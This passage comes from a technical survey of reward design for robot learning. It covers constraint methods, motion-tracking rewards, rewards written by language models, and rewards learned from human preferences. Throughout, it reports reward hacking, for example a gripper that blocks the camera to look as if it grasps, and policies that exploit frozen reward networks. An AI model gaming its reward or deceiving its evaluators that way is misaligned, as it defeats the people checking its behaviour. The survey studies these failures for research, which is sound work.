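A method based on Lagrange multipliers let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees. ROGER matched the speed of the unrestricted robot while almost always respecting the limits. The paper gives ROGER's advantage over fixed penalties and CRPO as 50 per cent, but the speeds it reports differ by a factor of two. A real robot of the same weight then learned to walk from scratch in under an hour, without falling in any of five trials.

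The engineer still chooses which quantities to penalise and what limits to set. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, used 58 per cent more torque with ROGER than with the standard reward, though still well within the torque limit. The researchers left the standard simulated humanoid out of their tests because it did not learn to walk properly with the training settings they used for the other robots.

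An engineer can plot ROGER's weights to see when balance took priority over speed. But the weights depend on recent behaviour, so there is no fixed formula for comparing two trajectories in advance, as the checks described earlier do. The reward also leaves much of the gait unspecified. On flat ground, the real robot took short steps and barely lifted its feet, and on a greased whiteboard it learned to slide forward. Both gaits stayed within the tilt limits, so an engineer who wanted higher steps would have to specify them in the reward.

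### Copying a recorded movement

A recording of a person's movement can replace many reward terms for posture, foot timing and arm swing. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong et al., 2025) scores how closely selected parts of a humanoid's body match a recording in position, orientation, velocity and rotation speed. It adds these four scores with equal weights and subtracts only three penalties, for joints near their limits, abrupt actions and collisions between body parts.

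In *OmniRetarget*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reused this reward and its weights without tuning. They added a term for moving objects and trained a humanoid to carry boxes, climb platforms and crawl over slopes. They count five reward terms in total, although the body term combines four scores and the object term covers position and orientation.

Equally weighted scores do not have equal influence, because their tolerances differ. Each score has the form exp(−error²/σ²), where σ is the tolerance. *PHUMA* (2025) lists a σ of 0.3 metres for position and 1 m/s for velocity. A position error of 10 cm then lowers the position score by about 10 per cent, while a velocity error of 0.1 m/s lowers the velocity score by only 1 per cent. The tolerances therefore act as weights, though they have physical units. Liao and colleagues set them by experiment.

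This short reward depends on a clean recording. People and robots have different proportions, so a simple conversion can leave the robot's hands inside a box or its feet sliding along the floor. Other teams compensate by adding reward terms for slipping and foot timing, while Yang and colleagues correct the movement before training. Their program searches for robot poses that preserve the spatial relations between body, object and ground, with strict limits on overlap, foot sliding and joint motion.

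They compared the result with three earlier conversion tools, PHC, GMR and VideoMimic, using the same reward and training settings for all four.

| Conversion tool | Success when handling objects | Success on terrain |
|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | 82% | 95% |
| PHC | 71% | 53% |
| GMR | 51% | 79% |
| VideoMimic | 4% | 52% |

Success here means that the robot stayed close enough to its own converted recording that the run was not ended early. The test is loose for objects, which could be up to a metre from their recorded position. For movements without objects or terrain, an existing set of converted recordings also reached 100 per cent success.

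The researchers again made adjustments by hand for a backflip off a wall. The robot's rigid foot cannot bend like a human one, so they removed the reward term for foot orientation and doubled the position error at which a run ends. Longer rewards are also still in use. *MimicAll* (2026), which covers several humanoids, lists ten tracking terms and six others, including foot air time and survival.

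### What a recording cannot specify

A recording is easy to inspect because an engineer can watch it. But the tracking reward averages errors over the body, so it can hide a serious one, as happened in Bora's logs. Suppose the reward covers 14 body parts and one hand is 30 cm too far to the side while everything else is perfect. The position score is still 93 per cent, although the hand would miss the box. Liao and colleagues end a run if a hand or foot is at the wrong height, but that rule would not catch this sideways error.

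The reward also penalises any departure from the recording, even one that would suit the robot better. If the recorded movement is physically impossible for the robot, good tracking leads to failure, as it did in Bora's leg-lifting task. Yang and colleagues' policies cannot sense boxes or platforms, so they depend on the scene matching the recording. The researchers partly address this by generating variations with different box positions and platform heights. Policies trained and tested on the full set succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent on the original movements.

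For some tasks, no suitable recording exists. Nobody can demonstrate with their own body how a robot with six wheeled legs should move, and a fusion controller has no body movement to copy. Other tasks specify only a result, such as reaching a destination without hitting anything. For these, Liao and colleagues train a second model on the movements of their tracking policies and steer it during operation with simple cost functions, such as one for reaching a waypoint or avoiding an obstacle. An engineer can change the task without retraining but has to write the cost functions by hand.

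## Language models that write and revise reward code

A language model can write reward terms that an engineer would otherwise write by hand. It writes a program from a description of the task, then revises the program after each round of training based on the results. Most of these programs are still weighted sums of named terms, so engineers can read them and apply the checks described earlier. Writing more versions takes little effort, but each one requires a training run.

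### One round on a button-pressing task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records one round of this process for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and information about the simulator, and writes eight reward programs. It does not see the reference reward.
2. Software checks that each program runs. All eight do.
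3. A standard algorithm trains one policy on each program for a million steps.
4. The benchmark measures how often each policy presses the button. The best succeeds 89 per cent of the time and the worst never does.
5. The system keeps the best program and shows the language model how each of its components, including terms for reaching, pressing and centring, changed during training. The model then writes a revised version.

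The 0 and 89 per cent figures come from the same round, so they show how much first attempts vary, not how much revision helps. A team that trained with only one of the eight programs might have got an arm that never pressed the button.

The component statistics in the last step are meant to show the model what to change. Suppose the reaching term quickly climbs to its maximum while the pressing term stays at zero. The arm has learned to touch the button without pushing it, so the model might add credit for a partial press. The success rate alone would be zero whether the arm touched the button or never moved.

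### Eureka and the first generated rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced this version of the loop in *Eureka*. Their system gave GPT-4 the simulator's source code and asked for 16 reward programs per round over five rounds. They ran the whole search five times for each task, generating up to 400 programs.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on 24 of 29 tasks (83 per cent). Eureka generated many rewards for each task and ranked them by the task metric, while the designers gave only one. This favoured Eureka, but the researchers used training settings that suited the designers' rewards.

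When GPT-4 received only the task metric, without the component statistics, Eureka's average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. In another test, starting the search from a designer's reward produced a reward that beat both the designer's original and the reward Eureka found without it, on every task chosen for the test. The Eureka paper suggests that designers know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

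The paper prints one reward program with its revisions, for a robot hand that turns an object. In the first version, one term increased with the distance between fingertips and object, so the hand earned more by keeping away. The revised term is exp(−10 × distance), which correctly rewards closeness. The revision also adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which applies above a speed of 0.5:

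penalty = exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

This formula mistakenly penalizes the hand less as the object spins faster. The penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5. An engineer can find the error by putting two numbers into one line of code, which would be impossible with a learned reward. But someone has to check, because the name "angular velocity penalty" suggests that the term works as intended, and the search keeps any program that scores well.

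### Six methods and 30 design choices

Many later systems changed parts of the loop, but each team used its own tasks, language models and training settings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested six methods under the same conditions on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward.

| Method | Main difference | Policies trained per search |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the single best reward after each round | 40 |
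| REvolve | Keeps several separate groups of rewards and combines members within a group | 40 |
| RF-Agent | Keeps a tree of past rewards and can return to earlier branches | 40 |
| R* | Swaps components between rewards and refits their numbers | 40 |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and skips training if the reward ranks failures above successes | 4 |
| RDA | Uses a model that processes images and text to judge the policies | 40 |

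REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA beat it on the fourth, HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently outperformed another. CARD scored lower, though by less than the researchers had expected, and used about a tenth of the training.

They also switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in whichever of Eureka, RDA and CARD could use them. Over nine tasks, only four choices clearly helped:

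- testing the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the model see four turns of its earlier work

Across nine tasks, there was no clear benefit from supplying the simulator's source code, adding advice on reward engineering, starting from the best earlier policy or giving feedback on individual reward components. In Eureka's own tests, by contrast, removing component feedback greatly reduced performance. The two sets of tests used different tasks and language models, and nine tasks may be too few to show a real effect clearly. The evidence that component statistics help a language model is therefore mixed, even though they help engineers find faults.

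The researchers then tried 24 combinations of simple choices on four tasks and settled on one, ERA-U, which adds five choices to RDA. Without needing a new search algorithm, ERA-U and a variant that ranks candidates by the reference reward took the top two places overall, both with and without the tasks used for development.

### Why later rounds gain little

Scores improved less with each round. The researchers think this is because most of the programs are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients.

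A hypothetical version of the button task shows why such adjustments can have little effect. The arm earns up to 1 per step for reaching the button and up to 5 for pressing it, so hovering at the button earns 1 and pressing it earns 6. If the model raises the second weight to 8, the totals become 1 and 9, and pressing is still best. The new weight might speed up learning, but it doesn't change the goal. If the arm hits the button hard enough to break it, no choice of these two weights will help, because the formula has no term for force.

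Ma and colleagues (a different team from Eureka's) found a similar lack of variety in their Gran Turismo study. Adjusting only the weights was enough to make nearly all the generated rewards agree almost perfectly with the best one. This may be partly because they instructed the language model to avoid adding or substantially changing components unless absolutely necessary.

Weights can still matter a great deal. The same team took two poor rewards, adjusted their weights to imitate the best reward, and retrained. One agent improved, but the other finished higher in races while colliding more often, even though its reward was almost perfectly correlated with the best one.

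*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and it rose slightly over five rounds. This is only indirect evidence that the rewards changed little between rounds, because a reward could change a lot while staying equally far from the reference. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce better policies, so the searches improved behaviour without rediscovering the designers' formula.

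Revision helped on some harder tasks. With a fixed total of 16 reward programs, Eureka got about the same results on seven of ten robot-arm tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or spread them over several rounds. On the other three, including inserting a peg and opening a drawer, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results.

### Judging behaviour from video

Eureka needs a task metric to rank its rewards. A metric such as "the package reached the target" may not capture how the robot got it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid instructed to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it. Trained on a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package to the target instead.

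The RDA system splits the instruction into subtasks. A model that can interpret images observes each trained policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. The model gave "place both hands on the rear face" a score of 0.5 and reported weak hand contact.

RDA then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the average is 0.4 but the lower score is 0, so pushing with one hand earns nothing for forward movement. The total is still a sum of named terms, so engineers can still split a return into components. But a low reward for forward movement could now result from poor hand contact instead of a slow package.

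The package reached the target reliably from early in the search, while the instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over five rounds. On four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on that score and Eureka averaged 0.47, but RDA had slightly lower task success. Another vision model assigned the instruction-following scores, and it could make some of the same mistakes as the judge that guided the search.

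*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives reason to worry about such blind spots. The table compares the benchmark scores with the paper's raters' judgements of task completion from 257 clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Correlation between people and benchmark | Average human rating | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
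| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The two lowest correlations probably have different causes. On Assistax, where the videos often hid the contact with the patient, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark. An automated judge would need force measurements as well as video. On HumanoidBench, people gave lower ratings because the reference reward gives credit for flailing. Visual judgement may be more useful than the score in that case.

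When Claude Opus 5 was also tested as a judge, its ratings of poor policies were about as close to the benchmark as people's were. On the best policies, its average error was about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for people. A search that relies on this judge therefore gets less accurate ratings as its policies improve. Access to simulator data may help. ERA-U, which shows its judge the robot's states as well as images, outranked every published method in the comparison.

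*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a visual score can be from a physical measurement. For a four-legged robot told to trot, a video model rated policies from an older method, Language to Rewards, 4.61 out of 5 and ROOT's policies 4.67. A measure computed from the simulator gave them 9.8 and 86.8 per cent respectively. That measure multiplies scores for staying up, speed, footfall pattern and smoothness, so one low score can make the total low, but the video rating of the older method's policies reflected almost no fault.

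ROOT stores every past reward with its policy and a critique of the policy's video, and can return to an earlier version when a revision performs worse. People preferred its policies in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

### Replacing the reward of a champion racer

The Gran Turismo study compared generated rewards with one that experts had refined over a long period. GT Sophy, an agent that has beaten top human players, trains on a reward with eight components: progress along the track, places gained or lost, time off the course, contact with walls, contact with other cars, collisions that seem to be the agent's fault, large steering changes, and frequent steering changes.

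Ma and colleagues asked for an agent that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and a filter based on the trajectory alignment coefficient kept five for training. A vision model, GPT-4.1, then used images and driving data to describe short clips of two agents at a time, and a language model picked the better agent in each pair. One of the researchers watched the overall winner of these comparisons and wrote feedback for the next round.

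In the final test, each agent raced four laps against 19 game-controlled cars, starting from last place. The researchers counted an agent as last if it spent more time off course or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran each version of the system ten times.

| Version | Runs within the limits | Runs that placed better than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance behind the leader |
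|---|---|---|---|
| Five rewards trained per round, human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Five rewards trained per round, feedback from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy's distance was 318 m, and a human expert's was 549 m. The best generated reward beat the experts' reward, but even with human feedback, seven in ten runs did not. Without human feedback, seven in ten runs broke the limits and were counted as last. The test used one car on one track, and the limits favoured GT Sophy because they were based on its own results.

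The system's judge agreed with human experts on 74 per cent of pairs, close to the 79 per cent on which the experts agreed with each other. Its agreement fell to 63 per cent when it had only video, so it depended heavily on the driving data. The filter probably helped little, because it needed about 100 judgements to predict reliably which reward would produce the better agent. Each round added only ten, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last.

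The generated rewards broadly resembled GT Sophy's. All 200 included terms for progress, collisions and track limits, and 91 per cent had one for smooth driving. But 55 per cent also rewarded staying near the centre line, although the fastest way through a corner usually uses the full width of the track. Knox and colleagues criticised this kind of shaping in rewards for self-driving cars.

### When to trust a generated reward

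*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied faults in generated rewards for small grid worlds, such as one in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Two faults were common. Some programs misread the simulator's variables, and others rewarded partial progress so heavily that finishing the task no longer mattered, like the one-way bonus in the corridor example.

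The system runs a short trial and checks for warning signs, such as a high average reward with a success rate below 20 per cent. It then prompts the language model to repair the reward. On a larger version of the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without shaping and 97.6 per cent with repaired rewards.

Much of that gain may come from telling the model about common faults. When the researchers gave the same warnings before the first attempt, repairs made no statistically reliable difference in any of six comparisons, covering three models and two tasks. The warning signs also failed on running and hopping robots, which have no simple measure of success.

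The same study shows why it is risky to base a decision on a single generated reward program. On the key-and-door task, the standard deviation of success rates was 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards, but only 0.3 points between repeated training runs on the same reward.

A trial run can also mislead if the policy is still too weak. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *RHYVE* that a reward's usefulness depends on how much the policy has already learned. A weak policy may need a reward for approaching a handle, while a better one may need a reward closer to the actual task.

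One method pauses training at several points and makes a copy of the learner for each candidate reward. It trains each copy briefly on its reward and compares the results on the task metric. If the same reward does best every time, the method uses it throughout. If one reward does best early and another does best consistently later, the method switches from the first to the second. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch.

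The test used a simulated robot arm working on a cabinet, with three hand-written rewards. Early comparisons were unstable or favoured the reward for beginners, while later ones consistently favoured a different reward. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| Training | Peak success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
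| Short warm-up on the beginner's reward, then the task-focused one | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training accounts for about 70 per cent of the gain in peak success, but none of the gain in final success. The best final score is still low, and the warm-up has to be the right length.

When language models wrote the rewards, the benefit depended on the set of candidates. The short warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set and from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. For the second set, the paper reports both 0.298 and 0.125 as the result of the schedule that the method chose in advance, so it is unclear whether the comparisons helped there. Every approach reached the maximum score in a ball-balancing task and failed in a cube-stacking task.

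These results are a warning for any search that ranks rewards after short runs, as the Gran Turismo system did.

### What people still have to supply

Language models now write most of the reward code and review much of the agents' behavior. In each Gran Turismo run, a person commented on four of the 20 agents. None of these studies measured how many hours of an engineer's time this saves, and it requires more computing. Each Gran Turismo trial agent takes about two days to train, so one run uses around 40 machine-days before the final training. The searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used less computing, at roughly 24 GPU-hours each for the humanoid tasks.

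People still have to define success. Eureka needs a metric that someone has already written, and an automated judge needs an accurate task description and enough information to apply it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome. The automated judge scored the obscured clips anyway, and people noticed the problem. Ma and colleagues also had to name and annotate the game's variables clearly before a language model could use them.

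Even a correct metric can leave out something people care about. In one Eureka experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback for a running humanoid with a person's written comments. They showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and of the one with the best automatic score. A large majority preferred the first policy, which ran slightly slower but with a steadier gait.

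## Rewards learned from human preferences

The people who preferred the steadier humanoid could recognise a good gait without writing a formula for one. Preference-based reward learning relies on this ability. A person repeatedly chooses the better of two examples of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function, usually a neural network, to these choices.

### How a choice between two clips becomes a reward

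Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this method up to simulated robots and Atari games. Their system repeats these steps:

1. The policy runs in the simulator and produces trajectories. At first it is untrained.
2. The system cuts two clips from the trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, marks them as equally good or skips the pair.
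3. A reward network learns to predict all the choices collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn more of the reward that the network predicts.
5. The improved policy produces new clips, and the person compares those.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability of a choice. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of the network's rewards over clips A and B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

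P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the network gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then P(A) is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training raises the total for the chosen clip and lowers the total for the other. The adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong if the person picks B, because the network gave that choice a lower probability.

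People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, which limits the predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip to 95 per cent. Without this limit, a single careless answer could distort the network badly.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. When the clips are the same length, adding 5 to the reward for every step leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine this constant. In the earlier example of a robot that can walk, shuffle or stand, such a constant changed which behaviour was best because some runs ended early. Christiano and colleagues made all their runs the same length so that the rule for ending a run would not reveal the task. This also makes the unknown constant harmless.

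### Learned and written rewards in 2017

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had hand-written rewards. They hid these rewards from the learner and used them only to score the finished policies. With 700 comparisons per task, the learned rewards produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the hand-written rewards, but training was less stable.

The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher written reward. Policies trained with 1,400 of its answers did slightly better than those trained with the written reward itself. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes learning easier.

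Human answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated judge's to equally useful, except on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. For Ant, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and these answers worked better than the simulated judge's, although the written reward had a similar bonus.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where the written reward is the game score. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game.

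| Game | Who compared the clips | Result compared with training on the score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Simulated judge | Equal or close, with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Simulated judge | Close in the end, but slower |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Simulated judge | Large improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | People | Better |
| Qbert | People | Failed to pass the first level |

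In Enduro, a racing game, an untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it learns little from the score. People gave it credit for getting close to the cars ahead. In Qbert, short clips may have been too confusing for people to judge. Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

Comparing clips took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for one Atari agent cost about $25.

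For tasks with no existing reward, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team then spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Training on the hand-written formula also produced a backflip, but the team found it "a lot less elegant", possibly because the formula rewards fast rotation and has no term for a clean landing. The comparison covers one trick, and the developers of the preference method wrote the formula, chose between the clips and judged the results. It shows that learning from preferences can be quicker for a behaviour that is easy to recognise and hard to describe, but not how much quicker it is in general.

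### Recent tests on legged robots

MAPL, the 2026 system in which a language model compared trajectories of a simulated four-legged robot, allows a more direct comparison of preference-based and hand-engineered rewards for walking. Chen and colleagues also trained the robot on an expert's ten-term reward, which included command tracking, torque, collisions and joint limits. They used 500 pairs of trajectories for each preference-based reward and trained five policies per method.

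The language model, GPT-5-mini, judged velocity tracking, stability and smoothness separately. The reward network had one output for each, and the researchers combined the three with hand-set weights. On all four terrains, the resulting policies followed velocity commands about as well as policies trained on the expert's reward, and better on some.

The robot learned nothing useful from a single overall verdict on each pair when the researchers tested a version of LAPP, an earlier method, without the written reward it normally includes. On 100 pairs, the language model's overall verdicts agreed with the expert's reward 63 or 68 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. Its separate verdicts agreed 88 per cent of the time on velocity, 76 per cent on stability and 98 per cent on smoothness.

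The main test measured only how well the robot followed commands, which is the purpose of just two of the expert's ten reward terms. A policy could do well on it while using more torque or hitting its joint limits more often. In a separate check on flat ground, however, MAPL's robot stayed closer to the right height and more level than the expert's.

The researchers also still had to do some reward design. They prompted the language model to prefer a steady body height and few stumbles, much as they would in a written reward. The weight on smoothness was 0.1 on flat ground and waves but 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. They found that the exact weights mattered little as long as velocity and stability had more weight than smoothness, so three weights were probably easier to set than ten.

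MAPL did not use human judgements. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most preference research in robotics replaces people with a reward function to save money. If that function is a benchmark's hand-written reward, the study measures how well a network can recover that formula. It can't show whether people's preferences would lead to a better robot.

People sometimes disagree with a hand-engineered reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips while seeing each clip's return under that reward. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

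Other pairs are too similar for people to judge. *DAPPER* (2025) describes a system for legged robots that learns which pairs people can tell apart and mainly shows them those. It needed fewer comparisons than earlier methods, and its policies also ran on a real robot. But it trains a new policy from scratch every time the reward network changes, so it probably takes less of people's time but more computing.

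### Errors that people can't see

A person can judge only what a clip shows. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties for their tests because the people judging the robots couldn't see torque. On a real robot, engineers would need some other way to protect the motors.

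People can also mislead the network by trying to help. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that people favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Some agents then repeated the same fruitless movements, like the corridor robot that went back and forth to collect a bonus.

### Why the comparisons have to continue during training

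As a policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has compared, and the network's rewards there may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally went on and on.

Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from successful runs on nine Atari games, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents. None of the new agents did significantly better than the original ones, although a fully trained network should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found behaviours for which the network predicted too much reward, so their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed.

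The original runs used the same kind of network without lasting exploitation. Each new exploit soon appeared in the clips, where the judge could mark it down. However, the judge was usually a program with access to the real score. A person might miss some exploits, as the gripper example shows.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

A reward network can predict choices almost perfectly and still produce a useless policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot-arm tasks. They took the labels from the written reward and collected no new ones while the policy was training.

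| Task | Choices predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The problem was the learned reward, not the learning algorithm. In the feeding task, the bad policy earned 277 under the learned reward, while the good one would have earned only 124.

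Tien and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, in which the network relies on something that happened to accompany good behaviour in the data instead of what made the behaviour good. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which is positive in front and negative behind.

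With a reward of minus the signed distance, a spoon at the mouth correctly scores higher (0) than one 20 cm in front of it (−20), but a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth scores higher still (+10), so the robot tried to move the spoon past the patient's head. The test comparisons didn't reveal the error because they came from the same kind of run as the training data.

Enlarging the network did not reliably help. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, often helped, but the feeding error came from a relevant input. Missing inputs also caused failures. When the network could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97 to 4 per cent because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also could not observe the food but was trained with the hand-written reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

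The researchers also tried penalising the policy for straying from the behaviour in the training data. This made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists and offers a partial remedy. The researchers trained reward networks for a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. When they swapped the colours, accuracy fell from 98 to 54 per cent. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83 to 17 per cent, well below chance, because the network mostly followed the colour.

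One remedy is for people to give a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". The software converts the reason into a direction in the network's internal description of a trajectory. Training then pushes the network to predict the choice from the part of the description along that direction rather than from the rest. In one test, a single network learned four tasks from images, with the larger cube red in two tasks and blue in the others. On the picking task with swapped colours, its accuracy was 53 per cent without reasons and 96 per cent with them.

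Hwang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot. They used a program to supply both the choices and the reasons for them, and real people may give vague or mistaken reasons.

### Inspecting a learned reward

A simple way to inspect a reward network is to plot its output while the policy runs. OpenAI displayed the predicted reward beside each game and found that the Seaquest network had learned to assign value to oxygen, which the player's submarine needs. The display shows when the reward rises, but the viewer has to guess why.

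If a written reward is available, engineers can plot the learned reward against it. When the two agree, the points lie on a straight line. Ibarz and colleagues made this comparison over sequences of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from human choices did not match the game score, partly because people had marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score.

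A saliency map shows how steeply the reward rises or falls as each input changes. For the reaching arm, the map showed that the network's reward increased as the arm's tip moved away from the target along one axis, and also rose slightly with joint speed. Because the joint speeds could become very large, the arm could get more reward from moving its joints fast than from reaching the target, so it folded up and spun. Tien and colleagues could identify the fault because each input had a physical meaning, whereas a saliency map of a camera image would only mark regions of the picture.

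The researchers used EPIC, the distance between reward functions described earlier, to measure how far the learned rewards were from the written reward. Networks trained on noisy choices were closer to it than networks trained on error-free choices when the distance was measured on the training transitions, but further away when it was measured on transitions from the trained policies. Engineers therefore need to check a learned reward on the behaviour it produces as well as on the behaviour it was trained on.

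*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's answers before and after training on human feedback, and fits a reward that explains the change. It then splits this reward into a sum of features, which people interpret by reading the answers that activate each one most. The reconstructed reward correlated with the real one at 0.89 or higher, and the features identified answers that exploited the reward with more than 90 per cent precision. The method needs known examples of each exploit, and its tests did not include robots.

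These tools recover parts of a formula, such as an input that moves the reward in the wrong direction. MAPL is partly readable by design, because an engineer can see whether a trajectory earned its reward for velocity, stability or smoothness. However, the network that produces each score is as hard to interpret as any other.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Hand-written reward | Reward learned from preferences |
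|---|---|---|
| Readability | Engineers can read every term, but may misjudge how the terms add up | Engineers depend on plots and tests that explain parts of the network |
| Human work | Experts write terms, diagnose faults and adjust weights | People compare clips, and experts set up the network and the questions |
| Fixing a known fault | Edit the formula and retrain the policy | Add comparisons that show the fault, then retrain the network and the policy |
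| New situations | The formula still applies, but may omit something that now matters | The network's output may be wrong in ways nobody can predict |
| Exploitation | Policies exploit missing or badly measured terms | Policies exploit the network's errors and whatever the judge can't see |

If an engineer had written the faulty feeding reward as a formula, replacing the signed distance with the absolute distance would take one edit, and the engineer could check the result at three spoon positions before training. To fix a learned reward, someone would have to supply comparisons in which the spoon is behind the head. The network might then learn to avoid that one region without learning that distance matters in every direction.

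But people can correct a reward network without diagnosing the fault. Someone who sees the spoon behind the patient's head can rate the clip lower without knowing what a signed distance is. More comparisons would not help, however, if the fault lay outside the reward, as it did in Bora's leg-lifting task.

Yu and colleagues consider it much easier for people to give feedback than to write a reward formula, but point out that the learning process also needs careful design. Each comparison also carries very little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that one person provides a few hundred bits per hour, and found that adding demonstrations by a skilled player typically halved the human time needed.

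Preferences are most useful when a behaviour is easy to recognise in a short clip but hard to quantify, as with the backflip. People need to keep comparing clips throughout training, which is easiest in a simulator. Under these conditions, people who know nothing about robotics can teach a skill in an hour or so, and they can penalise clumsy movements that no engineer thought to include in a formula.

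A written reward has the advantage over a learned one when the requirements are quantities that a sensor can measure, such as speed, torque or contact force. Engineers can then test the reward on imagined accidents before any robot moves, and it can cover things that video doesn't show, like how hard the Assistax arm presses on its patient. Engineers still have to give each quantity enough weight.

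## Hand-written features with learned weights or corrections

Engineers can write the parts of a reward they understand and let a program learn the rest from data. The learned part may be the weights, a correction to the total, or one component that the simulator can't calculate. All three approaches keep some named terms, but they differ in how much of the reward an engineer can still read and in what happens when the learned part is wrong.

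### Treating the written reward as evidence

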